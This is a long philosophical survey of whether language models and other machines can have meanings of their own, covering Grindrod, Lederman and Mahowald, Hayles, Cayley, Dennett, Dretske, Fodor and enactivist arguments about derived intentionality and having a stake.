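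The connection is the easier condition to meet, because it can run through text, as it does for everyone who knows of Aristotle today. For the function, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider more than next-word prediction. When people rate a model's answers for truth and developers train it on the ratings, the model acquires the function of matching the facts. A user who gives the model a worked example of a task may set a standard of correctness for that conversation. The model might also learn some standards from prediction itself, such as the rules of noughts and crosses, if its training text contains enough games.

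The stop sign example helps explain why ratings could matter. Suppose a model has an internal state that becomes active for drugs that irritate the stomach and makes "with food" a more likely continuation. The state lowered prediction error both by matching facts about the drugs and by matching what people write about them. The two nearly always agree in the training text, just as stop signs and blue sky appeared together in the photographs. They differ when many websites repeat the same mistake about a drug. A rater who trusts only the websites will miss the mistake, but one who checks with a pharmacist and gives it a low rating supplies an example that separates the two, as a photograph of a stop sign against a brick wall would.

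Grindrod doubts that ratings can make this much difference. Like Lederman and Mahowald, he points out that models nobody has rated write well, and he finds it odd that a fairly small later stage of training should separate states with meaning from states without it. This isn't obviously odd, since a locksmith's last few strokes of the file can turn a piece of metal that opens nothing into a key for a particular door. The argument also applies less well to models that developers reward for solving problems or writing working programs, because that training contributes a good deal to what those models can do. His other point is harder to answer. A model could learn to continue text, perhaps very well, in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing, so success at prediction can't by itself show that a model's states are about the world.

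Grindrod therefore leaves theories of mental content aside and turns to theories of linguistic content, which explain what it takes to use words that already have a meaning. He uses two. In the first, Gareth Evans distinguished *producers*, who meet the bearer of a name and add to what people associate with it, from *consumers*, who only use what others have contributed. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of all the names they use. They have stored a great deal of the information that goes with names. For instance, a model given "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" can classify the names as those of a person, a place and an organisation. Evans thought a speaker must also intend to take part in the practice of using a name, but Grindrod drops this condition.

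The other theory is Millikan's account of language. She holds that a word stays in use because speakers and hearers both benefit from its having a regular effect. Declarative sentences stay in use because they often give hearers true beliefs, and they do this by corresponding to how things are, as a bee's dance corresponds to the position of nectar. An utterance belongs to this history if the word's usefulness helps explain why someone or something has produced the word again. An ant's track fails this condition because its shape is a coincidence. In Grindrod's view, a simple program that chooses each word based only on the one before it also fails, because it has picked up so little of what makes people use a word. A language model has picked up much more. When the hospital's chatbot writes "Take the tablet with food", part of the explanation is that pharmacists kept using those words because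 the advice helped patients avoid stomach pain.

If this is right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong to think that a sentence needs a speaker with intentions to have meaning. Grindrod accepts that he still has to explain what settles the sense of an ambiguous word, and suggests that the later course of the conversation might. But his argument gives little support to the view that machine meaning is independent of human meaning, because on his account the model uses meanings that belong to its human teachers' language. A consumer relies on producers, and the function of "with food" comes from generations of people talking to one another.

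### Names nobody had used before

A model would have a better claim to meanings of its own if it could give something a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to describe a real historical figure of its choice under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. They think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. If nobody in the training text used the name for him, the model can't have inherited the reference from that text.

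In their other example, which involves no historical figure, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe the picture. Suppose it draws a house, calls the chimney "Plim" and writes that Plim is to the left of the door. Nobody could have referred to this chimney in the training text, because it didn't exist until the model drew it. This is a problem for bibliotechnism, the view that models only pass on what people have already written.

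Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intentions of the people who rate answers, build models, write prompts or read the output could explain the new names. They are not satisfied with any of these explanations, though they think readers' intentions are the most promising. A camera that saves a picture as "IMG_4032" also gives a new thing a new name, but its designers set a rule that covers every picture it takes, and nobody set such a rule for Plim.

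A defender of bibliotechnism could answer that new names get their reference from the existing conventions of English. By convention, "I'll call the chimney Plim" makes "Plim" a name for the chimney. This explains the drawing fairly well, provided that a naming sentence can work when nobody intends it to. It explains Marion Starlight less well, because much of the description also fits Robespierre's ally Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined with him. If the name refers to Robespierre alone, something other than the conventional meaning of the words in the description must determine that.

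An author's intention would do this easily. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a model could have such an intention if interpretationism is true. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by the combination of how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of situations it covers, and how easily people can work the predictions out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing unless there is a separate way to tell when the apple wants to fall. But if a woman wants coffee and believes that the café sells it, her friends can predict that she will go there, that she will stop after a few cups, and that she may well go back tomorrow. Physics might in principle predict her movements more exactly, but nobody could do the calculation.

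Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist can make a similar case for language models, which solve word problems, keep track of the people and objects in a story, and reason about social situations, though not always well. Describing a model as predicting the next word may be accurate, but it is little practical help in working out what the model will write about a story. Models sometimes contradict themselves or get the right answer by exploiting an accidental pattern in the data, so the case has gaps. Interpretationists can allow for this, because people have beliefs and desires even though these don't explain everything they do, such as shivering or making slips of the tongue.

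This doesn't require a model to be conscious, and a user's impression doesn't settle the matter. Someone who chatted for an hour with ELIZA, an early program that answered from stored patterns, might have sworn it had beliefs. Interpretationists say he would have been wrong, because the stored patterns explain its replies, including its blunders, better than beliefs do. A model's intentions would therefore not depend on what its users think of it, and a name it introduced could have a meaning that no person had given it or read into it.

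Whether "Marion Starlight" is such a name depends on the model's later answers. If the model had settled on Robespierre, those answers should have Marion Starlight come from Arras, where Robespierre was born, and should match his family and schooling rather than Saint-Just's. If the answers switch between the two men when someone repeats the questions from the same point in the conversation, the idea that the model had Robespierre in mind predicts very little, and interpretationists would, by their own standards, have no good reason to credit it with that intention.

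## The view that people and machines make meaning together

N. Katherine Hayles thinks a computer can make meaning without having a mind like a person's, but only together with people. She developed this argument in 2019 from Terrence Deacon's account of how living things came to use signs. She accepts most of it, but not his claim that computers are only conduits for the people who program them.

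### Meaning without autonomy

When the temperature falls in autumn, a deciduous tree draws sap out of its branches and its leaves drop. The tree has no idea of winter, but falling temperatures have reliably come before winter throughout its species' history. Deacon and other writers on signs in living things describe such cases using terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The cold is a sign, the approaching winter is its object, and the withdrawal of sap is the *interpretant*, the response that connects the two. This kind of meaning is a response to something present that benefits the organism because of something absent. It doesn't require consciousness or a nervous system.

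Whether something can be a sign depends on the creature. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *umwelt* for the world as a creature can sense it and act in it. A woman's umwelt overlaps with her dog's but is never the same. Both may see a rabbit by the hedge, but only the dog can smell that a fox went past in the night.

Hayles agrees with Deacon that brains don't work like computers and that computers are not autonomous in the way organisms are. Computers depend on people, and nobody could have built them if signs had not first evolved in living things. But she denies that a thing must be autonomous or maintain itself to make meaning. Life could not have begun without self-maintenance, but computers develop in partnership with people, who supply what they need. She calls the mistake of applying biological requirements to computers *biologism*.

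In a computer, a designed purpose replaces survival and reproduction, which Hayles calls the First Great Inversion. A tree's response to cold matters because it helps the tree live, whereas an orchard control system that starts the heaters when it forecasts frost matters because the farmer wants apples. Deacon's supporters can object that nothing is at stake for the control system, and much of their dispute with Hayles is about whether that is important.

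One of Hayles's arguments against Deacon is weaker. Deacon wrote that a finished computation produces only a physical rearrangement of matter and energy in the device. Hayles replies that all 7.4 billion people on the planet would have to work full-time to do what computers do. This shows that computers make an enormous difference to the world, but so do container ships, which carry far more than porters could, and nobody thinks that ships make meaning.

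### Flexible programs on rigid gates

Interpretation requires the possibility of error. A fox misreads a sign when it follows a bird that seems to have a broken wing, and the bird flies off once they are far from its nest. Where only one response is possible, Hayles sees cause and effect but no interpretation. Logic gates therefore pose a problem for her, because a gate's inputs determine its output. Gates can go wrong, and cosmic rays sometimes flip a bit in memory, which is why computers crash more often at 30,000 feet than at sea level. But she accepts that such accidents come from outside and don't make the gates any less deterministic.

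She therefore looks for interpretation in whole programs, where many rules interact and the input is unpredictable. Organisms had to cope with uncertain surroundings from the beginning and developed abstract symbols very late, whereas computers started with abstract symbols and engineers have had to add flexibility. She calls this reversal the Second Great Inversion. Programmers can feed a program's outputs back in as inputs, or add values that are effectively random. *Evolution*, a program by Johannes Heldén and Håkan Jonson that writes variations on Heldén's poems, takes some of these values from data that include the cups of coffee in each episode of *Twin Peaks*.

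Randomness is not a good source of interpretation. A die can fall in six ways without interpreting anything, and the coffee count gives a program no basis for choosing one word over another. Hayles's better example is a program that needs a result from a subroutine and, to save time, guesses it and carries on. The program then checks its guess against the actual result and, if the guess was wrong, goes back and redoes the calculation. The program makes the guess itself, using a procedure that a programmer set up.

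### The computer's own umwelt

Searle's Chinese room puts a man in the computer's place, and Hayles thinks this invites readers to ask whether the computer understands as a human would. She asks instead what information exists somewhere in the machine and what the machine can respond to. She compares this with her own ability to wake within a minute or two of five o'clock. Something in her body keeps track of the time while she sleeps, though she doesn't know how. A computer likewise has information about the time, about how its layers of code fit together, and perhaps about whether it has a virus. These functions and procedures make up its umwelt. She grants that the computer doesn't understand them the way people understand things.

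So far this umwelt contains little except the computer. It becomes much wider once the machine has sensors, as in a design by Qureshi and colleagues for a robot that docks with a free-flying satellite. Hayles quotes their description of how it works:

1. The system estimates the satellite's position and orientation from camera images.
2. Units for perception and memory use the context to build a symbolic description of the scene.
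3. A "cognitive module" interprets the scene, using stored knowledge of how such scenes change. The result serves as a check on what the vision system has found.
4. The module plans how to reach the current goal, which allows the system to deal with unforeseen situations.

Hayles concludes that the robot has its own umwelt and pursues a goal within it. People have the further purpose of sparing astronauts a dangerous trip outside the spacecraft.

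She relies a good deal on the engineers' vocabulary, and engineers may write "knowledge" and "interpretation" only because the words are convenient. The check in the third step is better evidence. Suppose glare makes the satellite seem to jump two metres sideways. A system with information about how satellites move could reject that reading, treating its camera as wrong about something outside the system. An automatic door can't do this. But people wrote the robot's rules about moving satellites, just as Shakey's programmers wrote its symbols, so the example is weak evidence about machines that learn.

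### Networks of people and devices

Most computers work as part of what Hayles calls *cognitive assemblages*, shifting networks of people and devices in which information, interpretations and meanings circulate. One of her examples comes from Louise Amoore's study of ICITE, a data system for intelligence agencies for which Amazon Web Services had a $600 million contract. Its software finds patterns in material such as emails and social media posts, and analysts act on them. One analyst said it "allows us to say correlation is enough". Suppose the software links a man's posts to a suspect's. An analyst treats the link as grounds for suspicion, the police detain him, and the record of his detention becomes data for the next search. It would be hard to say which person or machine made him a "person of interest".

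Hayles counts bacteria, as well as machines, as partners. *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, a BSLS review of her 2025 book, describes her discussion of gene editing. Bacteria copy DNA from viruses that attack them and use the copies to attack the same viruses later. Scientists have adapted this mechanism to repair human genes, and Hayles regards the result as the joint work of human and bacterial cognition.

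The sociologist Bruno Latour had already argued that action is spread over people and things. One of his examples is the speed bump, which makes drivers slow down as a police officer would. Hayles cites him and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek to support the point that technologies are more than neutral tools, because they change what people can know. Unlike Latour, she draws a firm line between participants that interpret and those that don't. The speed bump helps to slow the car, but on her account it makes no meaning. To show that a computer makes meaning, she therefore has to show that it interprets, not just that it contributes to an action.

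The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gives machines a smaller part. He describes AI as a co-narrator of people's lives, but adds that it has no intentions and doesn't interpret anything. For instance, a company might train a hiring program on records of its past interviews. The program would then apply the interviewers' preferences to new applicants, and change the story that a rejected applicant can tell about her career. She would still have to work out what the rejection means, because the program can't. On this view, a machine can shape meaning without interpreting anything, a claim Deacon could accept.

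Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, question the distinction between appearance and reality, on which much of the debate about chatbots depends. They argue that we can describe what goes on with ChatGPT without this distinction. This would remove the question of whether a chatbot's advice is really meaningful or only seems so. But people need some version of the distinction in other cases. If the hospital's chatbot writes "I have checked your record", the patient needs to know whether any check took place.

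### Five criteria for cognition

Hayles extends her argument to chatbots in *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*. She calls a process cognitive if it interprets information in a setting that gives the information a meaning. Because this definition already uses the word "meaning", it can't explain what meaning is, and her account depends mostly on five criteria that she adds. She illustrates them with living things and then applies them, in a modified form, to language models.

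| Criterion | A living example | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Bogong moths navigate by magnetic fields | It takes in a "conceptual environment", the representations it builds from human texts |
| Interpreting | A frog's eye organises what it sees before the signals reach the brain | It relates words through networks of correlations |
| Responding flexibly | Tree frog embryos hatch early when a snake attacks the eggs | Its answers vary with the context, and even when the prompt is the same |
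| Anticipating | A dog waits at the door for a child to come home from school | It predicts how people will react in a given situation |
| Learning | Sensitive plants stop folding their leaves when repeated drops prove harmless | It learns to use language from its training text |

The criteria are meant to exclude automatic reactions. In 1853, Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put paper soaked in acid on their bellies. The frogs still raised a leg to wipe the acid away. Hayles says that this was not cognition, because the response was inflexible and involved no anticipation or learning. But frogs that had lost that leg used the other one. This seems somewhat flexible, which suggests that whether a creature meets the criteria depends partly on how someone describes its behavior.

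Applying the criteria to a language model stretches some of them further. The moth's magnetic field would be there without the moth, whereas a model's conceptual environment consists of representations that the model itself has built. Hayles acknowledges the difference, and says that a language model can't sense its physical surroundings. It would be simpler to count the user's message as what the model senses. Many current models also take in images and sound, so her restriction fits the older, text-only models best. (BSLS's reviewer already found the book's discussion of GPT-3 slightly dated.)

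Giving different answers to the same prompt is also weak evidence of flexibility, since the software draws tokens at random. Adjusting to context is much better evidence. If the patient says she takes her tablet at bedtime, a good chatbot will suggest a snack before bed instead of breakfast. Nearly all of the model's learning took place before she opened the web page. It can use what she has already typed, but the conversation doesn't change its weights.

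Even a system that meets all five criteria might have states whose content nobody can identify. The criteria can help show that a system interprets, but they don't determine whether a model's state for "food" is about food, the word "food", or something else that occurs with both. Hayles answers the charge that models are stochastic parrots by arguing that words also get meaning from other words, as dictionaries show. This is true, but a dictionary is only useful to someone who already knows some of the words in it. She concedes that a model's links to the world are fragile. For example, chatbots have invented references for lawyers' briefs.

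### A test with Henry James

In October 2024, Hayles questioned ChatGPT (version 3.5, by her account) about Henry James's *The Figure in the Carpet* (1896). In the story, the novelist Hugh Vereker tells the narrator, a young critic, that a single hidden idea runs through all his books, like a figure in a Persian carpet. A rival critic, George Corvick, announces that he has found the idea but dies before publishing it. Neither the narrator nor the reader ever learns what it is.

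Hayles chose the story partly because critics have never agreed about it. She also saw a parallel between the model and the story's narrator, who knows that Vereker's books contain a figure he can't see. Human writing is full of the sense of being a self, and a language model can detect that pattern everywhere without having the experience.

The results were uneven. In one session ChatGPT gave Vereker's name to the young critic and described the novelist as having no name. Hayles suspects that the phrase "the unnamed narrator" caused the error, because "unnamed" comes to work as a name. A simpler explanation is that the model had a poor record of the plot, but one mistake isn't enough to show which is right. When she asked why Corvick succeeded, ChatGPT attributed his success to "a fresh perspective and an open mind", for which she found little support in the text. It did better when she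 suggested that the hidden figure might be James's joke on his critics. Its answer adopted the idea, softened "joke" to "playful commentary", and listed three ways the story could fit that description. It did best on how the story relates to the sense of self. Hayles would have given a student an A for that answer, which included the point that the narrator's self-esteem depends on other people's opinions.

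Hayles concludes that the answers are far more than strings of likely next words. But the model was trained to predict the next word, and the correlations and inferences she describes may be how it does that. Her conversations are evidence against the idea that a model puts words together with no regard to the subject, but they can't show that the interpretations were new. She notes that plenty of criticism of the story is available on the web, and that ChatGPT's modest remarks about its own limits were so similar across sessions that programmers may have supplied them.

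No one can check the conversations by repeating them, either. Larsen (2026), reviewing Hayles's *Bacteria to AI*, reports that Hayles herself worries that readers have to take a critic's word for what a chatbot wrote. A newly written story would make a better test, because no criticism of it would exist. The tester could also change one event in the plot and see whether the model's interpretation changed to fit. Success would be good evidence that the model was responding to this particular story, but it would not settle whether the meaning of its sentences came from the model or from the conventions of English.

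### Cayley's objection

John Cayley, a poet who writes programs that generate text, thinks that Hayles gives digital representations of language the same standing as language itself. A word in a computer is a pattern of 1s and 0s that can be displayed as a word, and the machine processes it entirely by formal rules. In his view, it becomes language only when a person reads it and connects it with their own thought and memory. He points out that a program's output isn't human language just because both take the form of text.

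Cayley illustrates this with a short program he wrote, which reads its own code and prints 256 words from it, chosen more or less at random. He had been reading the philosopher Henri Bergson while writing it, and some of the output gave him new ideas about Bergson. He had named one variable "whatIAmGenerating", which meant something to him, but the program treated the name only as a string to split into words. He therefore prefers the term *codependency*, because the writer depends on the machine for the output and the output depends on people for its meaning. Hayles had credited his program *riverIsland* with knowledge of how its texts, sounds and images fitted together. Cayley replied that he had designed all those connections himself.

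That answer is convincing for *riverIsland* but less so for language models, since Cayley admits that he can't anticipate their responses as he can those of a simpler program like *Evolution*. He adds that models work with tokens, many shorter than words, and asks whether the words in their output are really there. But people also build words out of smaller pieces, such as letters and sounds, and the ink in a printed novel doesn't understand anything either. Cayley accepts that a reader has to bring the novel to life too, so the difference must be that a person wrote the novel. His objection then depends on the need for a speaker, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument did.

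Cayley also doubts that any feedback loop joins a reader's thinking to a model's processing. There is clearly a causal loop, because the patient's question affects the chatbot's reply, which affects her next question. His point is that only strings of symbols go round this loop, and that all the interpreting happens at her end. Hayles says that interpretations circulate through the whole network, but the exchange of messages doesn't show whether she or Cayley is right.

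### Whose meaning it is

Suppose the patient tells the hospital's chatbot that eating in the morning makes her feel sick. The chatbot asks whether her label gives a time of day, and when she says no, it suggests lunch. She decides to take the tablet with her soup at one o'clock. Nobody had this plan before the conversation, and it is natural to say that she and the chatbot worked it out together. But she could also work out a train journey with a map and a timetable, which don't interpret anything. Almost everyone in the dispute can agree that people and machines together produce results that neither would have produced alone. Only Hayles's stronger claim, that the machine does some of the interpreting, bears on whether the machine's meaning is separate.

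Coeckelbergh sometimes goes further and suggests that "AI" and "human" each become what they are through the process of making meaning together, rather than being fixed before they interact. If so, there are no two separate parties to divide the meaning between. This may describe well how a hospital changes over the years as its staff and patients get used to a chatbot. But an engineer can still disconnect the model, run it on her own computer and ask what its internal states are about.

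On the question of origin, Hayles argues that machine meaning is not separate, because computers work with signs that people had already evolved. Her own example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, complicates this. People gave it the rules and the aim of winning, but it developed its strategies by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Hayles reports that after 70 hours it could beat an earlier version by 100 games to 0.

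Her answer to the constitution question depends on how we read the claim that machines don't make meaning apart from people. It could mean that machines would not exist or have purposes without people, or that a machine's states mean something only while people interpret them. Her argument supports only the first reading. If everyone in mission control fell asleep, the docking robot would go on correcting its estimate of the satellite's position, and by her definition it would still be interpreting. This makes machine meaning more independent of people than her talk of partnership suggests. Cayley accepts the second reading, at least for text, since he thinks a program's output has no meaning until someone reads it.

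Hayles is clearest about the content question. In her view, umwelten overlap but don't coincide, so machines and people mean partly the same things. The docking robot and an astronaut can both keep track of the satellite, but only the astronaut has to worry that it might crush her hand. The overlap is harder to describe for a chatbot that writes "food" and has never eaten. Hayles says that language models know the human umwelt from the outside, as people know a bat's. A zoologist can't sense by sonar, yet she can say truly that a bat is hunting moths. In the same way, the chatbot's "food" might be about food. But the zoologist can see bats and moths for herself, whereas a model trained only on text can draw only on what people have written about food.

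## Whether a designed thing can have meanings of its own

In Hayles's account, a computer's designed purpose plays the role that survival plays for a tree. A critic can object that this purpose belongs to the designer, so any meaning that depends on it is borrowed. A critic can also object that nothing matters to a computer, whereas a tree that responds wrongly to autumn may die. Much of the disagreement about machine meaning is about these two objections. Daniel Dennett's answer to the first starts with a soft-drink vending machine.

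### A vending machine in Panama

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes an American vending machine with a device for recognising quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a state called Q and the machine accepts the coin. Q seems to mean something like "this is a US quarter". The device also enters Q for certain worthless metal slugs, because it responds to properties such as weight and thickness that they share with quarters. People call this a mistake, but nothing in the physics of the device makes it one. The device is a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because its makers and owners want it to detect quarters.

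Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama issued quarter-balboas struck from the same metal stock as US quarters, and according to Dennett, standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder picks the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, its function is now to detect quarter-balboas, and accepting a US quarter becomes a mistake.

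| What goes in | Accepting it in the United States | Accepting it in Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug of kind K | Mistake | Mistake |

Nothing inside the machine has changed, and an engineer who took it apart could not tell it from one made for Panama. Dennett says the meaning of its state on the first day depends on how the machine got there. If the franchise-holder chose it to accept quarter-balboas, it correctly detects the first one it accepts. If it arrived by accident, its state means nothing until somebody puts the machine to use.

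Few philosophers would object to this account of vending machines. When Dennett suggested discussing such a case, Jerry Fodor called it irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett and Fodor disagreed about people. Suppose someone takes Jones, who has seen many horses, to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species. He sees one and has the thought he would usually have on seeing a horse. Fodor and Searle would say there is a fact about whether he wrongly thinks "horse" or has some other thought, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett doubts that there is always such a fact about people, just as there is none about the vending machine beyond its history and use.

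### A robot that guards a sleeper

To support this, Dennett imagines someone who plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401 so she can see the twenty-fifth century. She can't count on her descendants to look after it. She could install the capsule somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So she puts it inside a giant robot that can move.

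The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for four centuries while its owner is unconscious, so it must make its own plans. Other sleepers may have robots that need the same energy, and it has to work out when to cooperate with those robots. In time it may take up projects she never considered. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon her for some other cause.

Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot only seems to plan and decide. Dennett then points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people in much the same way, as survival machines that natural selection has shaped to preserve genes. People also take up projects that do nothing for their genes, such as writing string quartets. The argument runs as follows:

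1. If a design process gave something its abilities for a purpose, any meaning in that thing is derived.
2. Natural selection is a design process, and it gave people their mental abilities.
3. Therefore, the meaning of people's thoughts is derived.

Dennett accepts the conclusion. In his view, a shopping list a woman keeps in her head has no more intrinsic meaning than one she writes on paper. He still holds that her thoughts and the robot's plans both have real meaning, which in each case depends on a larger set of purposes.

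This gives machines the same kind of meaning as people, but it makes human meaning less definite than most of us suppose. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve cells that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that in the wild such a pattern usually comes from another animal facing the viewer. Dennett therefore reads the cells' signal as roughly "someone is looking at you". But it might equally mean "predator", or "predator, rival or mate", and he thinks no fact beyond what the signal does for the animal could settle which is right.

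Dennett says the same about words. Suppose the people of a marshy region use "glug" for the explosive gas they sometimes meet there, which so far has always been methane. A visitor releases some acetylene, a different gas, and they call that "glug" too. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done determines whether the word covers only methane or similar gases as well. Dennett concludes there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake.

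### Whether natural selection has any meaning to lend

Natural selection, unlike the sleeper, has no intentions. Searle said that people extend their own intentionality to the tools they make, but selection has none to extend. Genes that helped bodies survive simply became more common. On this reply, calling selection a designer is a figure of speech, and nobody's thoughts could get their meaning from selection.

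Dennett answers this difficulty by arguing that selection can favour a feature for a reason without representing the reason. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but they spread because they circulate blood. His later paper *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* quotes a critic of 1868 who found it very strange that, on Darwin's theory, a perfect machine could come about without anyone knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks this is exactly what Darwin discovered.

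That explains how a process without purposes can produce things that have them, but it doesn't show that human meaning is borrowed. If selection represents nothing, it has no intentionality to pass on, so people's thoughts can have original intentionality in Speaks's sense even though selection produced their brains. Dennett uses "derived" more broadly, to include getting a purpose from a process that has no thoughts, so part of the dispute is about what the word means.

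The reply also gives a weaker reason to exclude machines than it first appears to, because it requires restricting the first premise to designers with minds. Suppose an engineer builds a survival robot, and on a distant planet an identical one evolves from simpler machines by a blind process of copying and selection. Both spend four hundred years looking for fuel and escaping from floods. On the restricted premise, the evolved robot's plans might be about fuel in their own right, but the plans of the engineer's robot could not be. It is hard to see why being designed by an engineer should make this difference between otherwise identical machines.

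Searle doesn't have to defend that result. He allowed that an artificial machine, whoever made it, could think if it had causal powers equal to a brain's. He can therefore reject the first premise and keep original meaning for people. But then he can't say that a machine's meaning is borrowed just because somebody designed the machine. His case against machines has to depend on the Chinese room and on causal powers that he didn't identify.

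Fodor resisted the idea that a state's purpose determines what it means. He wasn't sure the evolutionary story was false, but he found it unsatisfying and offered a different account of mistakes. Suppose a woman sees a cow, takes it for a horse and says "horse". Cows can cause her to say the word only because it is already connected with horses, and that connection doesn't depend on cows in the same way. Fodor concluded that the word means *horse* and that the cow caused an error, without having to say what the word or the thought is for.

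Dennett objects that the word might mean "horse, or something that looks like one", in which case she made no error. He thinks Fodor could rule this out only by relying on introspection or on the purposes he wanted to avoid. Fodor's account may also fail to separate people from machines. It compares two causal connections and doesn't mention brains, so a state inside a machine might meet the condition too.

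### What a machine learns for itself

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could give a machine meanings of its own. He began with devices such as doorbells. A ring is supposed to show that someone is pressing the button, even when a short circuit causes it. The people who installed the bell gave it this function, so Dretske called the function *assigned*. He thought that learning could give animals functions that didn't depend on anyone else's purposes. A dog might hear its lead rattle before every walk until a brain state triggered by the sound comes to make it run to the door. That state gets its function because the rattle indicated a walk, without anyone assigning it.

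When Dennett presented him with the survival robot, Dretske replied in a letter that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it from the moment of its creation. The engineers would have assigned the functions they built in, but what the robot learned in its first days or years might be its own. Dretske therefore gave up the premise that a designed thing's meanings are always derived.

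This creates a difficulty about innate behaviour in animals. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest before it has had time to learn. Dretske was willing to say that there are no innate beliefs or concepts, so the chick has no belief about eggs. Dennett answers that if trial and error during a lifetime can give a state a function, trial and error over the history of a species should too.

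Fodor had a different objection. On Dretske's account, a state can be wrong only after learning has settled what it means, and Fodor questioned whether learning has a definite end. For many AI systems it more or less does, because the developers stop training and fix the network's weights before release. But it would be strange if a state gained its meaning because a manager approved a release date.

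A more serious problem is that people choose a network's labels and rewards, and Dretske wanted functions that were independent of people's purposes. A dog's trainer also chooses the rewards, but the dog itself wants the biscuit. It is much less clear that a network wants a lower error score. If this difference is what matters, the objection is about whether the network has anything at stake, not whether it has a designer.

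Each side would need different evidence to change its mind about design. A follower of Dretske should credit a machine with meaning if training has given it a state that controls its behaviour because of what the state indicates, and if no one assigned the state that job. Experimenters can look for such states, but they would still have to argue about whether the people who chose the rewards had indirectly assigned the job. Searle's followers would need to know which powers of the brain produce meaning and whether a machine has them, and there is no accepted list of those powers. A follower of Dennett should reconsider if someone can convincingly explain what determines the meaning of "glug" without appealing to use or purpose. Fodor's theory is one attempt, but philosophers have not generally accepted it.

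### Constraints that a system makes for itself

Terrence Deacon's contrast between imposed and self-made constraints suggests why having something at stake might matter. As Hayles sets out his theory, there are three ways in which a system can behave towards constraints:

- Some processes lose them. Cream that starts in one part of a cup of coffee soon spreads through all of it.
- Some processes produce them. The storms in Jupiter's red spot circle in a steady pattern that nobody imposed, because of the way energy flows through the planet's atmosphere.
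- Living things preserve them. Chemical reactions in a cell build the membrane that keeps the ingredients together, and the reactions can continue only because the membrane is there.

The red spot has a pattern but no goal. On Deacon's account, a cell has the goal of continuing to exist, so things in its surroundings can be good or bad for it. A computer's constraints come from circuits that engineers designed, and running the computer does not maintain those circuits. Most cells would die if they stopped working for a year, but a laptop can sit in a drawer that long and still switch on.

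Wendy Wheeler adds that no machine chooses its own inputs, whereas even the simplest organisms do. Hayles replies that machines with sensors and moving parts also choose their inputs. A security camera that turns towards a noise selects what it records next. But Wheeler could respond that the camera's owner, not the camera, benefits from what it records.

### Living things and sense-making

*Enactivists* hold that a mind is something a living body does as it deals with its surroundings. They call this basic activity *sense-making*. To a hungry bacterium, for example, sugar is food because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) develops this idea from *autopoiesis*, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for a system that keeps producing its own parts. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production isn't enough, because by itself it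 distinguishes only life from death. For circumstances to be better or worse for an organism, it must also be able to change what it is doing before it reaches the point of death.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, applied this view to robots. Engineers had hoped to solve the problem of meaning by giving AI a body, but they still decided what counted as success. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low. This looks a little like hunger, but an engineer chose the battery level that sends it back, and a flat battery does the robot no lasting harm. Froese and Ziemke argue that an artificial agent needs values that come from its own organisation.

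Bishop and Nasuto make a similar point about what they call tin-can robots, whose parts someone else has made and fitted together. In an organism, by contrast, the body, its materials and the processes that control it help to produce and sustain one another. Bishop and Nasuto imagine a zombie mouse that avoids predators and finds food just as a real mouse does, but has nothing at stake and no inner life. They conclude that it would be a tin-can robot made from biological parts. The example illustrates their view but doesn't support it, because they stipulate that the mouse lacks understanding.

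Bishop and Nasuto also rely on the biologist Robert Rosen. In a living cell, enzymes drive the chemical reactions, including those that make the enzymes. Rosen called this *closure to efficient causation*. According to Bishop and Nasuto, Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved that a system either has complete closure or lacks it, so engineers can't approach it by adding one mechanical part after another. They compare this to trying to reach the Moon by stacking bricks. But Louie's proof concerns a mathematical model of how organisms are organised. Even if the model is right about every living thing, it doesn't show that only closed systems can have states that are about something.

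Experiments on the single-celled organism *Stentor coeruleus* show that learning doesn't require a brain, but they don't show that it requires a metabolism. *Stentor* has no nervous system, yet it responds less and less to repeated taps. Bishop and Nasuto report experiments that trace this to chemical changes in receptors on its surface, and say that these changes are the learning itself, not just a description of it. Someone who thinks machines can learn could make a similar claim, because training a network changes physical states of the computer's memory, and those changes alter how the network responds.

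### How survival could make a response wrong

The best argument that a system needs a stake to have meanings of its own comes from Mark Bickhard, whose theory Bishop and Nasuto adopt. He says that a representation is correct if acting on it helps the system keep itself going, and incorrect if it doesn't. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a substance that resembles sugar but can't be digested. It has made a mistake by a standard that no franchise-holder or labeller had to set. The vending machine has no such standard. If it accepts a slug, its owner loses a drink, but the machine is no less likely to survive.

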